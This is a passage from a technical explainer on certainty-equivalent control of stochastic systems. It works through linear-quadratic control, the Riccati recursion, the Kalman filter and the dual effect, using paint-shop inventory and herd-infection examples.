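# Certainty-equivalent control of stochastic systems: when it is optimal and when it fails

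## Control under uncertainty and the idea of certainty equivalence

Stochastic control is the mathematical study of how to steer a system whose behaviour is partly random. A shopkeeper who reorders before knowing what customers will buy faces such a problem, as does an engineer designing the heating for a house in changeable weather. An exact solution generally requires the whole probability distribution of everything uncertain, and the computation soon becomes too large to carry out. A common shortcut is to replace each uncertain quantity with an estimate, usually its mean, and then act as if the estimate were exact. A controller that does this is called certainty-equivalent. It is optimal in one important class of problems, but in others it may perform slightly or much worse than the optimal controller, depending on features of the problem that one can state precisely.

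### A stock with random demand

Take a shop that sells paint. Let x(k) be the number of tins on the shelf at the start of week k, measured from a target level, so that x = 0 means exactly on target and x = −4 means four tins short. In week k the shop orders u(k) tins, and customers change the stock by w(k), which is minus the week's demand. Then

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k).

We assume that the shop can return tins (a negative order) and that customers wait when the shelf is empty, so the equation needs no constraints. The same equation describes a room, where x is the temperature, u is the heating and w is the weather.

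The state x consists of the quantities that, together with future controls and disturbances, determine how the system develops. The order u is the control, and w is the disturbance. The stock alone is a sufficient state if demand is independent from week to week. If busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks, the state must also include last week's demand, because it helps predict future demand. The disturbance here is additive noise, meaning that it enters the dynamics as an added term and its distribution depends on neither the stock nor the order.

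A convenient cost for the shop is x(k)² + r·u(k)² for each week up to a horizon of N weeks, plus x(N)² at the end, where r sets the penalty on large orders relative to the penalty on missing the target. A problem with linear dynamics and a cost that is quadratic in state and control is called linear-quadratic. By week k the shop has its stock counts so far and its past orders. A policy is a rule that gives an order for any information the shop may have, and the aim is to find the policy with the lowest expected total cost.

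### Fixed plans and feedback

Unlike a policy, a plan is a list of N orders fixed in week 0 and carried out whatever happens. If demand were perfectly predictable, the best plan and the best policy would cost the same, because the plan could allow for everything that would happen.

With random demand, the gap between a plan and a policy can be wide. Suppose that orders are free, that only the stock after N weeks matters, and that weekly demand has variance s². The best plan is to order the mean demand each week, but the weekly surprises add up, so the final stock has variance N·s². A policy of ordering the mean demand and also correcting the current deviation from target removes the effect of every surprise except the last, which leaves a variance of s². Over ten weeks, the plan's expected squared deviation is ten times the policy's.

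Unlike the plan, a certainty-equivalent controller responds to past disturbances, because each one changes the stock from which it chooses the next control. Its calculation leaves out only the randomness of future disturbances. In week k, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015), the controller fixes all future disturbances at typical values, computes the best sequence of controls from the current state, and applies only the first. The next week it repeats the calculation from the new state. The slides also give an equivalent form that avoids replanning, in which the controller solves the deterministic problem once for every possible state, stores the best control for each, and looks it up as the system runs. In the example just given, the certainty-equivalent controller is exactly the feedback policy that keeps the variance at s².

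In slides from Stanford University, the stand-in value can also be the most likely disturbance or even a random draw. The slides describe certainty-equivalent control as another name for model predictive control, the engineering practice of planning over a finite horizon, applying the first control and planning again. According to the slides, the method is usually suboptimal but can work very well.

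### Working backwards from the last week

Judging a shortcut requires the exact answer, or at least a description of it. Searching through all policies is infeasible, because ten possible orders at each of a hundred stock levels give 10^100 different rules for a single week. In *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, a history of operations research in the 1950s, Klein traces the alternative to Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation. Bellman observed that, whatever the first decision is, the later decisions must form an optimal policy for the situation it leads to. Dynamic programming, the method he built on this observation, therefore solves for the last decision first and works backward.

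Let V(k, x) be the value function, the lowest expected cost attainable from week k onwards when the stock is x. At the horizon nothing remains to decide, so V(N, x) is just the final cost. For every earlier week,

V(k, x) = min over u of E( g(x, u) + V(k+1, x + u + w(k)) ),

where g is the cost of the current week and E denotes the average over the random demand. In words: for each possible order, add this week's cost to the expected cost of continuing optimally from wherever the order and the demand leave the stock, then pick the order with the smallest total. With a hundred stock levels and ten orders this takes a thousand averages a week, which is easy.

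Finding an optimal policy becomes hard when the state has many components or when the controller cannot observe it. If the controller cannot observe the state, the value function must take all the information available to the controller as its argument. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, point out that finding an optimal policy is then PSPACE-hard in general, and computer scientists widely believe that such problems have no efficient algorithm.

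The recursion also shows where certainty equivalence can fail. A certainty-equivalent controller replaces the average of V over all possible demands with the value of V at the mean demand, and it takes V from the deterministic model. If V is curved, the average differs from the value at the mean. But if the difference is the same for every order, the best order does not change.

### One week with squared loss

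Suppose there is one week to go, orders are free and the cost is the square of the final deviation. Write m for the mean of w and s² for its variance, and split w into m and a remainder w − m that averages zero. Expanding the square gives

E(x + u + w)² = (x + u + m)² + 2(x + u + m)·E(w − m) + E(w − m)² = (x + u + m)² + s².

The middle term vanishes. The order u affects only the first of the two remaining terms, and u = −x − m makes that term zero. The other term, the variance s², is the same whatever the shop orders. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) carry out the same split for vectors, with the squared distance replacing the square.

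Suppose the stock is two tins above target and demand is either 0 or 10 tins with equal odds. Mean demand is 5, so the shop should order 3 tins. It then ends the week five tins over or five tins under, at an expected cost of 25. Ordering 4 would leave it six over or four under, at an expected cost of 26. If demand were certain to be 5 tins, the best order would still be 3, but the cost would be zero. Uncertainty therefore raises the expected cost without changing the best order, so a better forecast would still be worth paying for.

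This result depends on the cost being the square of the deviation. If the cost is instead proportional to the absolute size of the deviation, the shop does best by aiming for the median of demand, which can be far from the mean when the distribution is lopsided.

### From production planning to control engineering

With more than one week the argument is less obvious, because next week's order will respond to this week's demand, and this week's order should take that response into account. The economists Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957) showed that the conclusion still holds for quadratic costs and linear dynamics. In *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, Theil defined a strategy as a rule that determines each action from the information available when it is taken. He proved that, under certain conditions, the first action of the best strategy is the same as the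 action one would choose if every uncertain element were equal to its mean.

The result covers only the first period, but Theil later explained in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* that this is not a serious restriction. The planner can treat the second decision in the same way a period later, since "by that time the second period will have become the first". This is the replanning procedure described above. In the same work, Theil credited the theorem to Simon and claimed the generalisation for himself, though the 2024 lecture notes also mention a similar result that Theil had published in 1954.

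Simon's interest was practical. According to Klein, the US Office of Naval Research was paying a group at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh to find decision rules for industry, and the group chose a paint factory with about 1,500 regularly stocked items. In Bricker's summary of the model, the state is the inventory and the previous size of the workforce, and the decisions are how much to produce and how many people to employ. The managers had desk calculators but no reliable distribution of future sales. By Simon's theorem, they needed only the expected sales if costs were quadratic. The group later forecast these with an average of past sales, weighted most heavily toward recent months. The rule took three hours to set up and five minutes a month to apply.

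The group calculated that the rule would have cut the factory's costs by 8.5 per cent a year over a six-year period. That figure compares a hypothetical record with the managers' actual one, so it measures the combined effect of the cost model, forecasts and rule against informal judgment, and doesn't test certainty equivalence by itself. The factory's true costs were not quadratic. The group chose a quadratic approximation because it made the problem solvable, and judged the loss of accuracy small.

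The theorem let economists separate forecasting, which does not require knowledge of costs, from optimisation, which does not require knowledge of the statistics of the shocks. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* describes first optimising as though the future were known and then substituting forecasts for the unknown values.

Control engineers took up the same combination of linear dynamics and quadratic cost in the 1960s, after Rudolf Kalman's work on optimal control and on filtering, the estimation of a changing signal from noisy measurements. They applied it to spacecraft guidance, among other problems. In such problems the controller has only imperfect measurements of the state, so the definitions had to cover uncertainty about the present as well as the future.

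### Certainty equivalence and separation defined

Suppose, then, that the shop's stock count is unreliable. Let I(k) be the information in week k, consisting of all the counts so far and all past orders, and let x̂(k) = E( x(k) | I(k) ) be the mean of the true stock given that information. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, restate a definition that the engineers Bar-Shalom and Tse gave in 1974. First take the noise out of the dynamics, let the controller see the state, and solve this easier problem. Call its optimal policy φ, so that the best control in state x is φ(k, x). The original problem has the property of certainty equivalence if

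u(k) = φ(k, x̂(k)) for every k

is an optimal policy for it.

Certainty equivalence is a property of the problem, by which Derpich and Yüksel mean the combination of the system, the cost and the set of allowed policies. One can build a certainty-equivalent controller for almost any problem, but it is optimal only for some.

Separation is a weaker property than certainty equivalence. It holds if some optimal policy has the form u(k) = ψ(k, x̂(k)) for some function ψ. The control still depends on the information only through the state estimate, so an engineer can build the estimator and the control rule separately. The rule need not be the deterministic one, φ, and certainty equivalence is the special case ψ = φ.

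Certainty equivalence also has a second meaning. Bozkurt and colleagues take the optimal policy for the stochastic system with the state visible and apply it to the state estimate. The model used to find that policy keeps demand random and removes only the error in the count. They trace the name "partially stochastic certainty equivalence" to the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas. For linear-quadratic problems with additive noise, the two meanings give the same controls because the visible stochastic system and its deterministic model have the same optimal policy. In other problems, the controls can differ.

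The difference shows in a small example where the shop has one week left and judges the result by its absolute deviation from target. Demand is 0 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2, so its mean is 2 and its median is 0. Whatever the count shows, the true stock is equally likely to be one tin higher or one tin lower. The table gives each rule's order when the estimated stock is exactly on target.

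| Rule | Order | Expected absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of the deterministic system, applied to the estimate | 2 | 3.2 |
| Policy of the visible stochastic system, applied to the estimate | 0 | 2.8 |
| Optimal policy | 1 | 2.6 |

The deterministic policy is based on mean demand, and the policy for the visible stochastic system is based on median demand. The optimal order is based on the median of demand and counting error combined, which differs from both. For any other estimate x̂, the optimal order is 1 − x̂, so it depends on the information only through the estimate. Separation therefore holds, but certainty equivalence fails in either sense. With squared loss, all three rows would show an order of 2.

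Keeping the demand random helped in this case, but the second reading, like the first, ignores the value of learning more about the state. Bozkurt and colleagues describe problems in which the controller may pay to learn the true state, as the shop might pay for a careful recount. A shop that follows a policy designed for a visible state never buys the recount, however cheap it is, because the policy assumes the state is already known.

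### Which deterministic model?

The first reading is ambiguous because replacing every random quantity with its mean does not always give a single deterministic model, as van de Water and Willems (1981) showed with very simple examples in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*. In the system x(k+1) = a(k)·x(k) + u(k), where a(k) is random and non-negative and only the square of the final state is penalized, the optimal last control is −E(a)·x. Putting the mean of a into the deterministic rule gives the same control, so the problem appears to have certainty equivalence. But the same random coefficient can be written as c(k)², perhaps because an instrument reports c. If a is 0 or 1 with equal odds, so is c, and replacing c with its mean gives a coefficient of 0.25, whereas replacing a with its mean gives 0.5. Whether certainty equivalence holds therefore depends on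 the notation, even though the physical system is the same.

Their remedy was to average the decision instead of the model. The certainty-equivalent control is the mean, given the observations so far, of the decision the controller would make now if it knew everything, including all future disturbances. That fully informed decision is the same number whether the coefficient is written as a or c², so its average is −0.5x in both notations.

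The remedy requires that averages of controls make sense. If a supplier delivers either no tins or ten, the shop cannot order the mean of five. Van de Water and Willems assumed a control space in which expectations exist. This assumption is harmless for linear-quadratic problems, because their controls are unrestricted vectors. They proved that, with Gaussian noise and linear measurements, these problems also have certainty equivalence under their definition, in discrete and continuous time, and that the resulting controller is the one engineers were already using.

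## Why noise drops out of linear-quadratic decisions

In the one-week paint problem, the variance of demand raised the expected cost but did not change the best order. The same is true over several weeks because the value function of a linear-quadratic problem is quadratic, so the one-week argument applies at every step of the backward recursion.

### The backward step

Suppose the shop stocks several paints, so that x(k), u(k) and w(k) are vectors with one entry per paint. Let w(k) now be only the surprise in demand, with mean zero, and let u(k) be the order beyond mean demand. The dynamics are

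x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k),

where the matrix A describes how the state develops by itself and B how the orders affect it. Week k costs x'Qx + u'Ru and the final state costs x'Fx. The prime turns a column into a row, so x'Qx is a weighted sum of squares and products of the entries of x. We assume that x'Qx and x'Fx are never negative, that u'Ru is positive for every nonzero order, and that the shop sees the whole state before ordering. The surprises are independent from week to week. Their covariance matrix W has the variances of the entries of w on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere.

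At the horizon the value function is V(N, x) = x'Fx. Now suppose that the value function of week k+1 has the form x'Px + q, where q is a constant. Write z = Ax + Bu for the state that the order would produce without noise. Then

E (z + w)'P(z + w) = z'Pz + 2z'P·E(w) + E(w'Pw) = z'Pz + trace(PW).

The middle term vanishes because w has mean zero. The last term is the sum of the products of matching entries of P and W, which equals the trace of PW (the sum of its diagonal entries). This week's order cannot change it, since P depends only on the dynamics and later costs, and W only on demand. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) expresses this step by showing that the gap between the average of the value function and its value at the mean disturbance is constant in a linear-quadratic problem.

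The order therefore only has to minimise u'Ru + (Ax + Bu)'P(Ax + Bu), exactly as it would without noise. The course notes *ECSE 506* do this by completing the square:

u'Ru + (Ax + Bu)'P(Ax + Bu) = (u + Lx)'(R + B'PB)(u + Lx) + x'(A'PA − A'PBL)x,

with L = (R + B'PB)⁻¹B'PA.

The first term on the right is never negative, and u = −Lx makes it zero. The matrix L is called the feedback gain. What remains is again quadratic in x plus a constant, which completes the induction. For each week,

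P(k) = Q + A'P(k+1)A − A'P(k+1)B·L(k),

q(k) = q(k+1) + trace(P(k+1)W).

The first line is the Riccati recursion. It does not contain W, so the gains are the same for every W, including zero. The noise affects only the second line.

The optimal expected cost from a starting state x is x'P(0)x plus the sum of trace(P(k)W) for k = 1 to N. Lall's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control* explains each trace as the average cost of a noise-free problem that starts in week k from a random state with covariance W. A demand surprise therefore costs as much as an equally large error in the starting stock of that problem.

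The recursion also makes large problems manageable. Ten paints, each with a hundred possible stock levels, have 10^20 combinations, far too many for a table of values. The recursion only has to compute a symmetric ten-by-ten matrix P, which has 55 distinct entries. *2B Linear Quadratic Control* contrasts this with general dynamic programming, which is intractable for most problems with continuous states of even moderate dimension.

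### Two decisions by hand

Take one paint, two weekly orders, A = B = 1 and all cost weights equal to 1. The matrices are now plain numbers, and the recursion runs from the bottom of the shop's calendar to the top:

| Week | P | Gain L |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (end) | 1 | no order |
| 1 (last decision) | 1 + 1 − 1²/(1 + 1) = 1.5 | 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 |
| 0 (first decision) | 1 + 1.5 − 1.5²/(1 + 1.5) = 1.6 | 1.5/(1 + 1.5) = 0.6 |

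The first gain is larger because an early correction lowers the cost of two later stock levels and a late one lowers the cost of only one. With surprises of variance s², the expected cost is

1.6x² + (1.5 + 1)s² = 1.6x² + 2.5s².

If the shop starts ten tins above target, it returns six. Without surprises, it is then four above, returns two and ends two above. The total cost is 100 + 36 + 16 + 4 + 4 = 160. If each week's surprise is instead +2 or −2 with equal odds, so that s² = 4, the shop still returns six tins first. It is then either six or two above target, and returns three or one respectively. The average total cost is 170, which matches the formula.

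The next table compares this policy with a plan that fixes both orders in week 0 and with a shop that knows both surprises before it orders. The expected costs of the plan and the shop are 1.6x² + 3s² and 1.6x² + s², respectively.

| Variance s² | Policy | Fixed plan | Surprises known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 4 | 170 | 172 | 164 |
| 100 | 410 | 460 | 260 |

The policy is the same in every row, but its cost more than doubles. The last column shows how much the shop could gain from better information about demand, although knowing the variance would not help the shop.

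The gap between the plan and the optimal policy widens over longer horizons. Lall simulated a randomly chosen system with five state variables, two controls and 30 periods. The optimal policy had an expected cost of 224.2, compared with 423.7 for a plan computed from the initial state with all disturbances set to zero, and 442.0 for no control. The plan and the policy use the same deterministic model, so the difference in their costs comes entirely from feedback. Knowing every disturbance in advance would have lowered the cost to 137.6.

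### What a different order would cost

There is a second proof, which *ECSE 506* credits to the control theorist Karl Johan Åström (1970), that does not work out an optimal policy week by week. It applies the completed square to whatever orders a policy happens to choose. The expected cost of any policy then equals the optimal cost found above plus the sum over all weeks of

E (u + Lx)'(R + B'PB)(u + Lx),

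where P belongs to the following week. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, derives the same split in continuous time: one term for the initial state, one for the noise and one for the departure from the optimal rule.

In the two-week example the expected cost of any policy is

1.6x(0)² + 2.5s² + 2.5·(u(0) + 0.6x(0))² + 2·E(u(1) + 0.5x(1))².

Returning five tins at the start instead of the optimal six adds 2.5 to the shop's cost, whatever the variance. The formula also explains the cost of the fixed plan, whose second order does not adjust for the first surprise. That order misses the best one by half of the surprise, which adds 2·s²/4 = 0.5s².

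If the shop runs indefinitely, P converges. In the example, its values are 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and so on, approaching 1.618, and the gain approaches 0.618. The total cost grows without limit because surprises keep arriving, so the usual criterion is the average cost per week. *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) restates the classical result that this average is trace(PW), which is 1.618s² here. The paper assumes that some linear feedback can stabilise the system and that any unstable motion shows up in the cost.

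### What the proof assumes

Linear dynamics and a quadratic cost keep the value function quadratic. If it were not quadratic, the noise might not separate from the order. For instance, if the value function were z⁴, its expectation would contain the term 6z²s², which depends on both the noise, through s, and the order, through z.

The noise must also be additive. If a supplier delivers a random share of each order, a larger order increases the variance of the delivery, so the minimisation must include that variance (a later section covers this case). And the shop must be free to choose u = −Lx for every x. If it couldn't return tins, it couldn't make the square zero when overstocked, and the value function for earlier weeks would no longer be quadratic.

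The cross term vanishes as long as w(k) has mean zero given everything the shop knows in week k, so the noise need not be independent over time. Its variance may change from week to week and may even depend on past demand, as long as the orders do not affect it.

The proof doesn't assume that the noise is Gaussian. The two-point surprises in the example are far from Gaussian, and any other distribution with mean zero and the same variance would give the same costs. Whether the noise is Gaussian matters only when the controller must estimate the state from imperfect measurements.

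### Disturbances that must be forecast

Paint sales often rise in spring and stay high for weeks. If a surprise this week helps to predict the next one, the mean of w given the shop's information is no longer zero. The cross term 2z'P·E(w), which contains the order, then stays in the calculation. The shop must therefore account for the predictable part of demand when it orders, though the unpredictable part still drops out.

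It helps to begin with disturbances that the controller can see coming. Liu, Lessard and Seiler (2024), in *Stochastic LQR Design With Disturbance Preview*, give the examples of a wind turbine that measures the approaching wind with a laser and a car suspension that scans the road ahead by radar. They prove that the Riccati recursion and the feedback gain stay the same. The value function gains a term that is linear in x, and the control gains a feedforward term, a response to disturbances that have not yet reached the state:

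u(k) = −L(k)x(k) − (R + B'P(k+1)B)⁻¹B'·[ P(k+1)w(k) + C(k+1)'P(k+2)w(k+1) + … ].

Here C = A − BL describes how much of a deviation the feedback leaves for the following week. The rule multiplies the weight on a disturbance by another such factor for each further week ahead. *A Structured Optimal Controller for Irrigation Networks* (2022) derives a rule of this kind for disturbances that are planned in advance. In the two-week example, the rule gives u(0) = −0.6(x(0) + w(0)) − 0.2w(1).

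A shop usually has only forecasts of future disturbances. According to *ECSE 506*, it should plan as if those forecasts were exact and replan each week, as in Theil's first-period theorem. When the shop observes its stock exactly, the right forecast is the conditional mean, whatever the distribution, as long as its variance is finite. This mean may be a complicated function of past demand.

Suppose that each surprise carries over half of the previous one and adds a fresh, independent part. Last week customers bought eight tins more than usual, so the last disturbance was −8 and the forecasts for the next two are −4 and −2. With ten tins too many on the shelf, the best first order is

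u(0) = −0.6·(10 − 4) − 0.2·(−2) = −3.2.

The shop should return 3.2 tins, whereas it should return six if surprises were independent. Returning six anyway would increase its cost by 2.5·2.8² = 19.6, even if it decided optimally the week after.

Distant forecasts matter much less than near ones. If the example runs indefinitely, the formula of Yu and colleagues gives weights of 0.618, 0.236 and 0.090 to the disturbances of the current week and the next two. The weights would decrease more slowly in a system whose feedback takes longer to remove a deviation. Their cost formula shows that, when the disturbances are independent, the average weekly cost falls from 1.618s² without any prediction to 0.618s² if the shop knows the current week's disturbance before ordering, and to 0.472s² if it also knows the next week's. Knowing all future disturbances would lower it only to 0.447s².

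Another way to handle correlation is to enlarge the state. Nylöf, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimality of Affine Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* that one can model correlated disturbances as the output of an auxiliary linear system driven by independent noise. In the shop, last week's disturbance d joins the stock as a second state variable, and the fresh part of demand becomes the new noise. The original proof then applies without change, and the first order is −0.6x − 0.35d, which again gives −3.2. Nylöf and colleagues write that temporal correlation breaks the separation principle, which is correct for a rule based on stock alone. Enlarging the state restores certainty equivalence in this example, but this method covers only correlations that a linear system can generate.

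It also requires the shop to know the correlations. Nylöf and colleagues study the case where the correlations are uncertain, by minimising the worst expected cost over all joint distributions within a set distance of a nominal one. If the nominal distribution is Gaussian or belongs to a wider family with elliptical contours, at least one optimal policy is still affine, meaning linear plus a constant. But its coefficients are optimised against the least favourable distribution, so they can depend on the nominal distribution and on the distance allowed from it. In their experiments, this policy had lower costs than standard linear-quadratic control when disturbances were correlated, and only slightly higher costs when they were not.

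### Linear costs and random coefficients

Under quadratic costs, randomness in A or B generally breaks certainty equivalence. Li and Bertsekas (2026), in *Semilinear Dynamic Programming*, identify a class of problems in which it does no harm, because the value function is linear. Their introductory example, which goes back to exercises in a 1976 book by Bertsekas, has a finite horizon and the dynamics

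x(k+1) = A(k)x(k) + f(u(k)) + w(k),

where A(k) and w(k) are random, with distributions that do not depend on the state, the control or their own past. The cost of each period is q'x + g(u), and f and g can be any functions for which the optimal cost is finite.

If the value function of period k+1 is c'x + d, its expectation is

c'E(A)x + c'f(u) + c'E(w) + d.

Only the means of A and w appear. The result is again linear in x plus a constant, so the same argument applies to every earlier period. The best control minimises g(u) + c'f(u) and does not depend on the state.

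In their main results the control may interact with the state, and the horizon is infinite. This requires more structure. The entries of the state and the cost of each period must never be negative, and the random parameters must be independent over time with a fixed distribution. Li and Bertsekas make four further assumptions:

- One step of dynamic programming turns any nonnegative linear function of the state into another, and a policy under which both the next state and the cost are linear in the current state attains the minimum.
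- At least one such policy keeps the average system stable, after any discounting of future costs.
- The state space contains a scaled version of every vector with nonnegative entries.
- Every nonzero starting state leads to a positive expected cost within some fixed number of periods.

Under these assumptions, they prove that the random problem and its averaged version have the same optimal cost. A policy from the class in the first assumption is optimal for one exactly when it is optimal for the other. In linear-quadratic problems the two costs differ, because noise raises the optimal cost.

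A small example shows both the result and the reason for it. Let x be the number of infected animals in a large herd, treated as a continuous quantity. Each case costs 1 a week. Without treatment, next week's number is 0.4 or 1.2 times this week's, with equal odds. Treating the herd costs another 1 per case and halves the multiplier. If c is the lowest expected future cost per case, then

c = min(1 + 0.8c, 2 + 0.4c).

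The solution is c = 10/3, and the farmer should treat. The equation contains only the mean multipliers, 0.8 and 0.4, so any distribution with the same means would give the same choice and expected cost.

Suppose instead that the cost next week is the square of the number of cases. Without treatment, the expected cost is 0.8x², but squaring the expected number of cases gives only 0.64x². The difference, 0.16x², is the variance of the multiplier times x². With treatment, the difference is only 0.04x². A deterministic model would therefore understate the benefit of treating, because treatment reduces the variance as well as the mean.

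The restriction to nonnegative states matters because the farmer's choice multiplies x. The smaller coefficient in the equation for c gives the lower cost when x is positive, but the larger one would when x is negative. The value function would then have a kink at zero, and its average would no longer equal its value at the mean. In higher dimensions, nonnegativity isn't enough to guarantee a linear value function. If one switch changes the growth of several groups at once, the best setting may depend on how many cases are in each group, and Li and Bertsekas note that the value function may then not be linear.

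Their formulation also avoids the ambiguity that van de Water and Willems found in replacing random quantities with their means. The deterministic problem uses the mean next state and the mean cost, and does not replace the underlying parameter with its mean. If the multiplier is the square of a measured quantity, the problem uses the mean of the square, whether the model is written in terms of the multiplier or the measured quantity.

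Random coefficients that are correlated over time need a larger deterministic problem, much as correlated demand did. Li and Bertsekas let the parameter follow a Markov chain, where the probabilities for the next value depend only on the current one, and let the controller see the current value before it acts. For the herd, wet weeks might tend to follow wet weeks. A single average multiplier then loses information about the weeks ahead. The equivalent deterministic problem has one copy of the state for each parameter value, weighted by the transition probabilities, so with r values and n state variables it has rn variables. It still has the original semilinear form, and the same algorithms solve it. The linear-quadratic problem with Markov coefficients does not reduce to its ordinary Riccati equation in this way. Its dynamic programming solution requires a separate matrix for each parameter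 value, and the equations for these matrices are coupled.

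## When the state is only partly observed

The rule u = −Lx requires the true state, but shops miscount their stock, and many controllers never measure part of the state. The robots in Lee's notes, for example, measure their joint angles and have to infer velocities. If the measurements are linear in the state and the noise is Gaussian, the best control is still −L times an estimate of the state, because orders change the stock level without changing how accurately the shop knows it.

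### The Kalman filter

Suppose that in week k, before ordering, the shop obtains the measurement

y(k) = Hx(k) + v(k).

The matrix H describes what the shop measures. If the shop counts only the total of two paints, H adds the two corresponding entries of x. The counting error v(k) has mean zero and covariance matrix D. The counting errors, the demand surprises and the initial stock are Gaussian and independent of each other. These assumptions, together with the dynamics and cost of the previous section, define the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem.

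Given the shop's information, the stock then has a Gaussian distribution, so its mean x̂(k) and covariance matrix Σ(k) describe it completely. The Kalman filter updates both every week in three steps.

First it predicts. Last week's estimate and order give an expected stock x̄, and the uncertainty M of this prediction includes the new demand surprise:

x̄(k+1) = Ax̂(k) + Bu(k), M(k+1) = AΣ(k)A' + W.

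Then it compares the new measurement with the one it expected. The difference, y − Hx̄, is called the innovation. Finally it corrects the prediction by a multiple of the innovation:

x̂ = x̄ + K(y − Hx̄), Σ = M − KHM, with K = MH'(HMH' + D)⁻¹.

For a single paint with H = 1, the filter gain is K = M/(M + D), which minimizes the error variance after the correction, (1 − K)²M + K²D. The less accurate the prediction is relative to the count, the more weight the filter gives the count. With several state variables, K also corrects the estimates of unmeasured variables whose prediction errors are correlated with those of the measured ones.

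The two-week example has feedback gains of 0.6 and 0.5 and demand surprises of variance 4. Suppose the counting error has variance 3 and the shop initially expects to be ten tins above target, with variance 6.

| | Week 0 | Week 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted stock (variance) | 10 (6) | 4.8 (6) |
| Count | 13 | 1.8 |
| Innovation | 3 | −3 |
| Estimated stock (variance) | 12 (2) | 2.8 (2) |
| Order | −7.2 | −1.4 |

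The variances in the table do not depend on the counts or the orders. The equations for M, K and Σ contain A, H, W and D but not y or u, so the shop can compute M, K and Σ for the whole horizon before it opens.

The orders drop out because the shop remembers them. Let x° and y° be the stock and the measurement that would have occurred if the shop had never ordered anything. Since the system is linear, the actual stock is x° plus the accumulated effect of past orders, and the actual measurement is y° plus H times that effect. The shop can calculate the effect and subtract it. It therefore has the same information about x° whatever it orders, and its error x − x̂ is the error in estimating x° from y°, which does not involve the orders. (Two controllers that do not know each other's actions cannot do this subtraction, and a later section takes up that case.)

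This argument does not require Gaussian noise. Derpich and Yüksel note that linear measurements with other noise still allow separation, although the conditional mean is then generally a nonlinear function of the data. The error variance may also depend on the data. Suppose the stock is either 0 or 10, with equal odds, and the counting error is uniform between −6 and 6. A count below 4 or above 6 reveals the stock exactly. A count between 4 and 6 leaves both values equally likely, so the variance is 25. Returning three tins beforehand would shift the stock and these limits by three, but the chance of an ambiguous count would still be one in six.

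### What estimation error costs

The completed-square formula of the previous section holds for any policy, including one that relies on miscounts. It gives the expected cost as the optimal cost with a visible state plus, for each week,

E (u + Lx)'S(u + Lx), where S = R + B'PB.

Now write x = x̂ + e, where e is the estimation error. The shop's information determines u and x̂, and given that information e has mean zero, so the cross term vanishes again:

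E (u + Lx)'S(u + Lx) = E (u + Lx̂)'S(u + Lx̂) + trace(L'SL·E(Σ)).

If the orders cannot change Σ, they affect only the first term on the right, which u = −Lx̂ makes zero. The feedback gain L is the same as in the noise-free problem. The second term is the additional loss from not fully observing the state.

In the example, this added cost is 0.9Σ(0) + 0.5Σ(1) = 2.8. With an estimated stock of 12 after the first count, the expected cost is 246.4, compared with 243.6 if the shop could see its stock exactly from then on. Halving the error variance of the counts would reduce the added cost to about 1.7. The shop can calculate this in advance and decide whether more careful counting is worth the wages, without changing its ordering rule.

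The feedback gain L thus depends only on the dynamics and the cost, and the filter gain K only on the dynamics, the sensor and the noise. Lee shows that an engineer can also check the stability of the two parts separately when the gains are constant. The equation for the estimation error does not contain the state, so the combined system is stable if the controller would be stable with a visible state and the filter's error decays on its own. This argument does not prove optimality, which required the cost calculation above.

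### The dual effect

The argument can fail because it assumes that the orders do not affect Σ. In the early 1960s the control theorist Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that a control may affect both the state and future uncertainty about it. The paid recount in the first section affects only the uncertainty.

The formal definition compares two runs of the same system. Fix one outcome of everything random: the initial state, the disturbances and the measurement errors. Run the system once with an arbitrary sequence of controls and once with all controls set to zero, and in each run compute the conditional covariance

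Σ(k) = E( (x(k) − x̂(k))(x(k) − x̂(k))' | I(k) ).

The control has no dual effect of second order if the two covariances agree at every time, for every sequence of controls and almost every outcome. The full definition also requires agreement after averaging Σ(k) over the later measurements with only the earlier ones held fixed. The definition for order r replaces the covariance with the r-th central moments of the state. A quadratic cost depends only on second moments, so only the second order matters here.

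Bar-Shalom and Tse used this definition in a 1974 theorem. They assumed linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, and zero-mean disturbances that are unrelated across periods and independent of the measurement noise. The measurement could be any function of the state and the noise, y(k) = h(x(k), v(k)). They proved that certainty equivalence holds for all permitted cost weights if and only if the control has no second-order dual effect.

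The calculation just given proves the "if" half. It uses the form of the measurements only to show that Σ does not depend on the orders. The result is useful because a nonlinear sensor can make estimation very hard while the control rule remains −Lx̂.

For the "only if" half, they considered the part of the future cost that comes from estimation errors. If certainty equivalence holds, this part either does not depend on the current control or is smallest exactly at u = −Lx̂. They ruled out the second possibility by varying R, the weight on the current control. A higher R makes −Lx̂ smaller, but R does not appear in the future cost of estimation errors, so the minimum of that cost cannot stay at −Lx̂ as R changes.

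### Where the converse fails

Derpich and Yüksel found the gap in this argument almost fifty years later. If the estimate x̂ is zero, −Lx̂ is zero for every R, so the minimum doesn't have to move as R changes.

Their counterexample has a scalar state with

x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu(k) + w(k)

and runs from k = 1 to k = 3. The initial state and the disturbances have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At odd times the sensor reports nothing. At even times it reports only the sign of the state.

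At time 1 the controller has only the initial distribution, so x̂ and the certainty-equivalent control are both zero. At time 2 the sensor reports whether x(2) is positive. Because u(1) is known, this reveals whether the random part, ax(1) + w(1), lies above or below −bu(1). The sensor is a quantiser with two cells. It reports only which of two intervals contains the random part, and u(1) sets the boundary between them.

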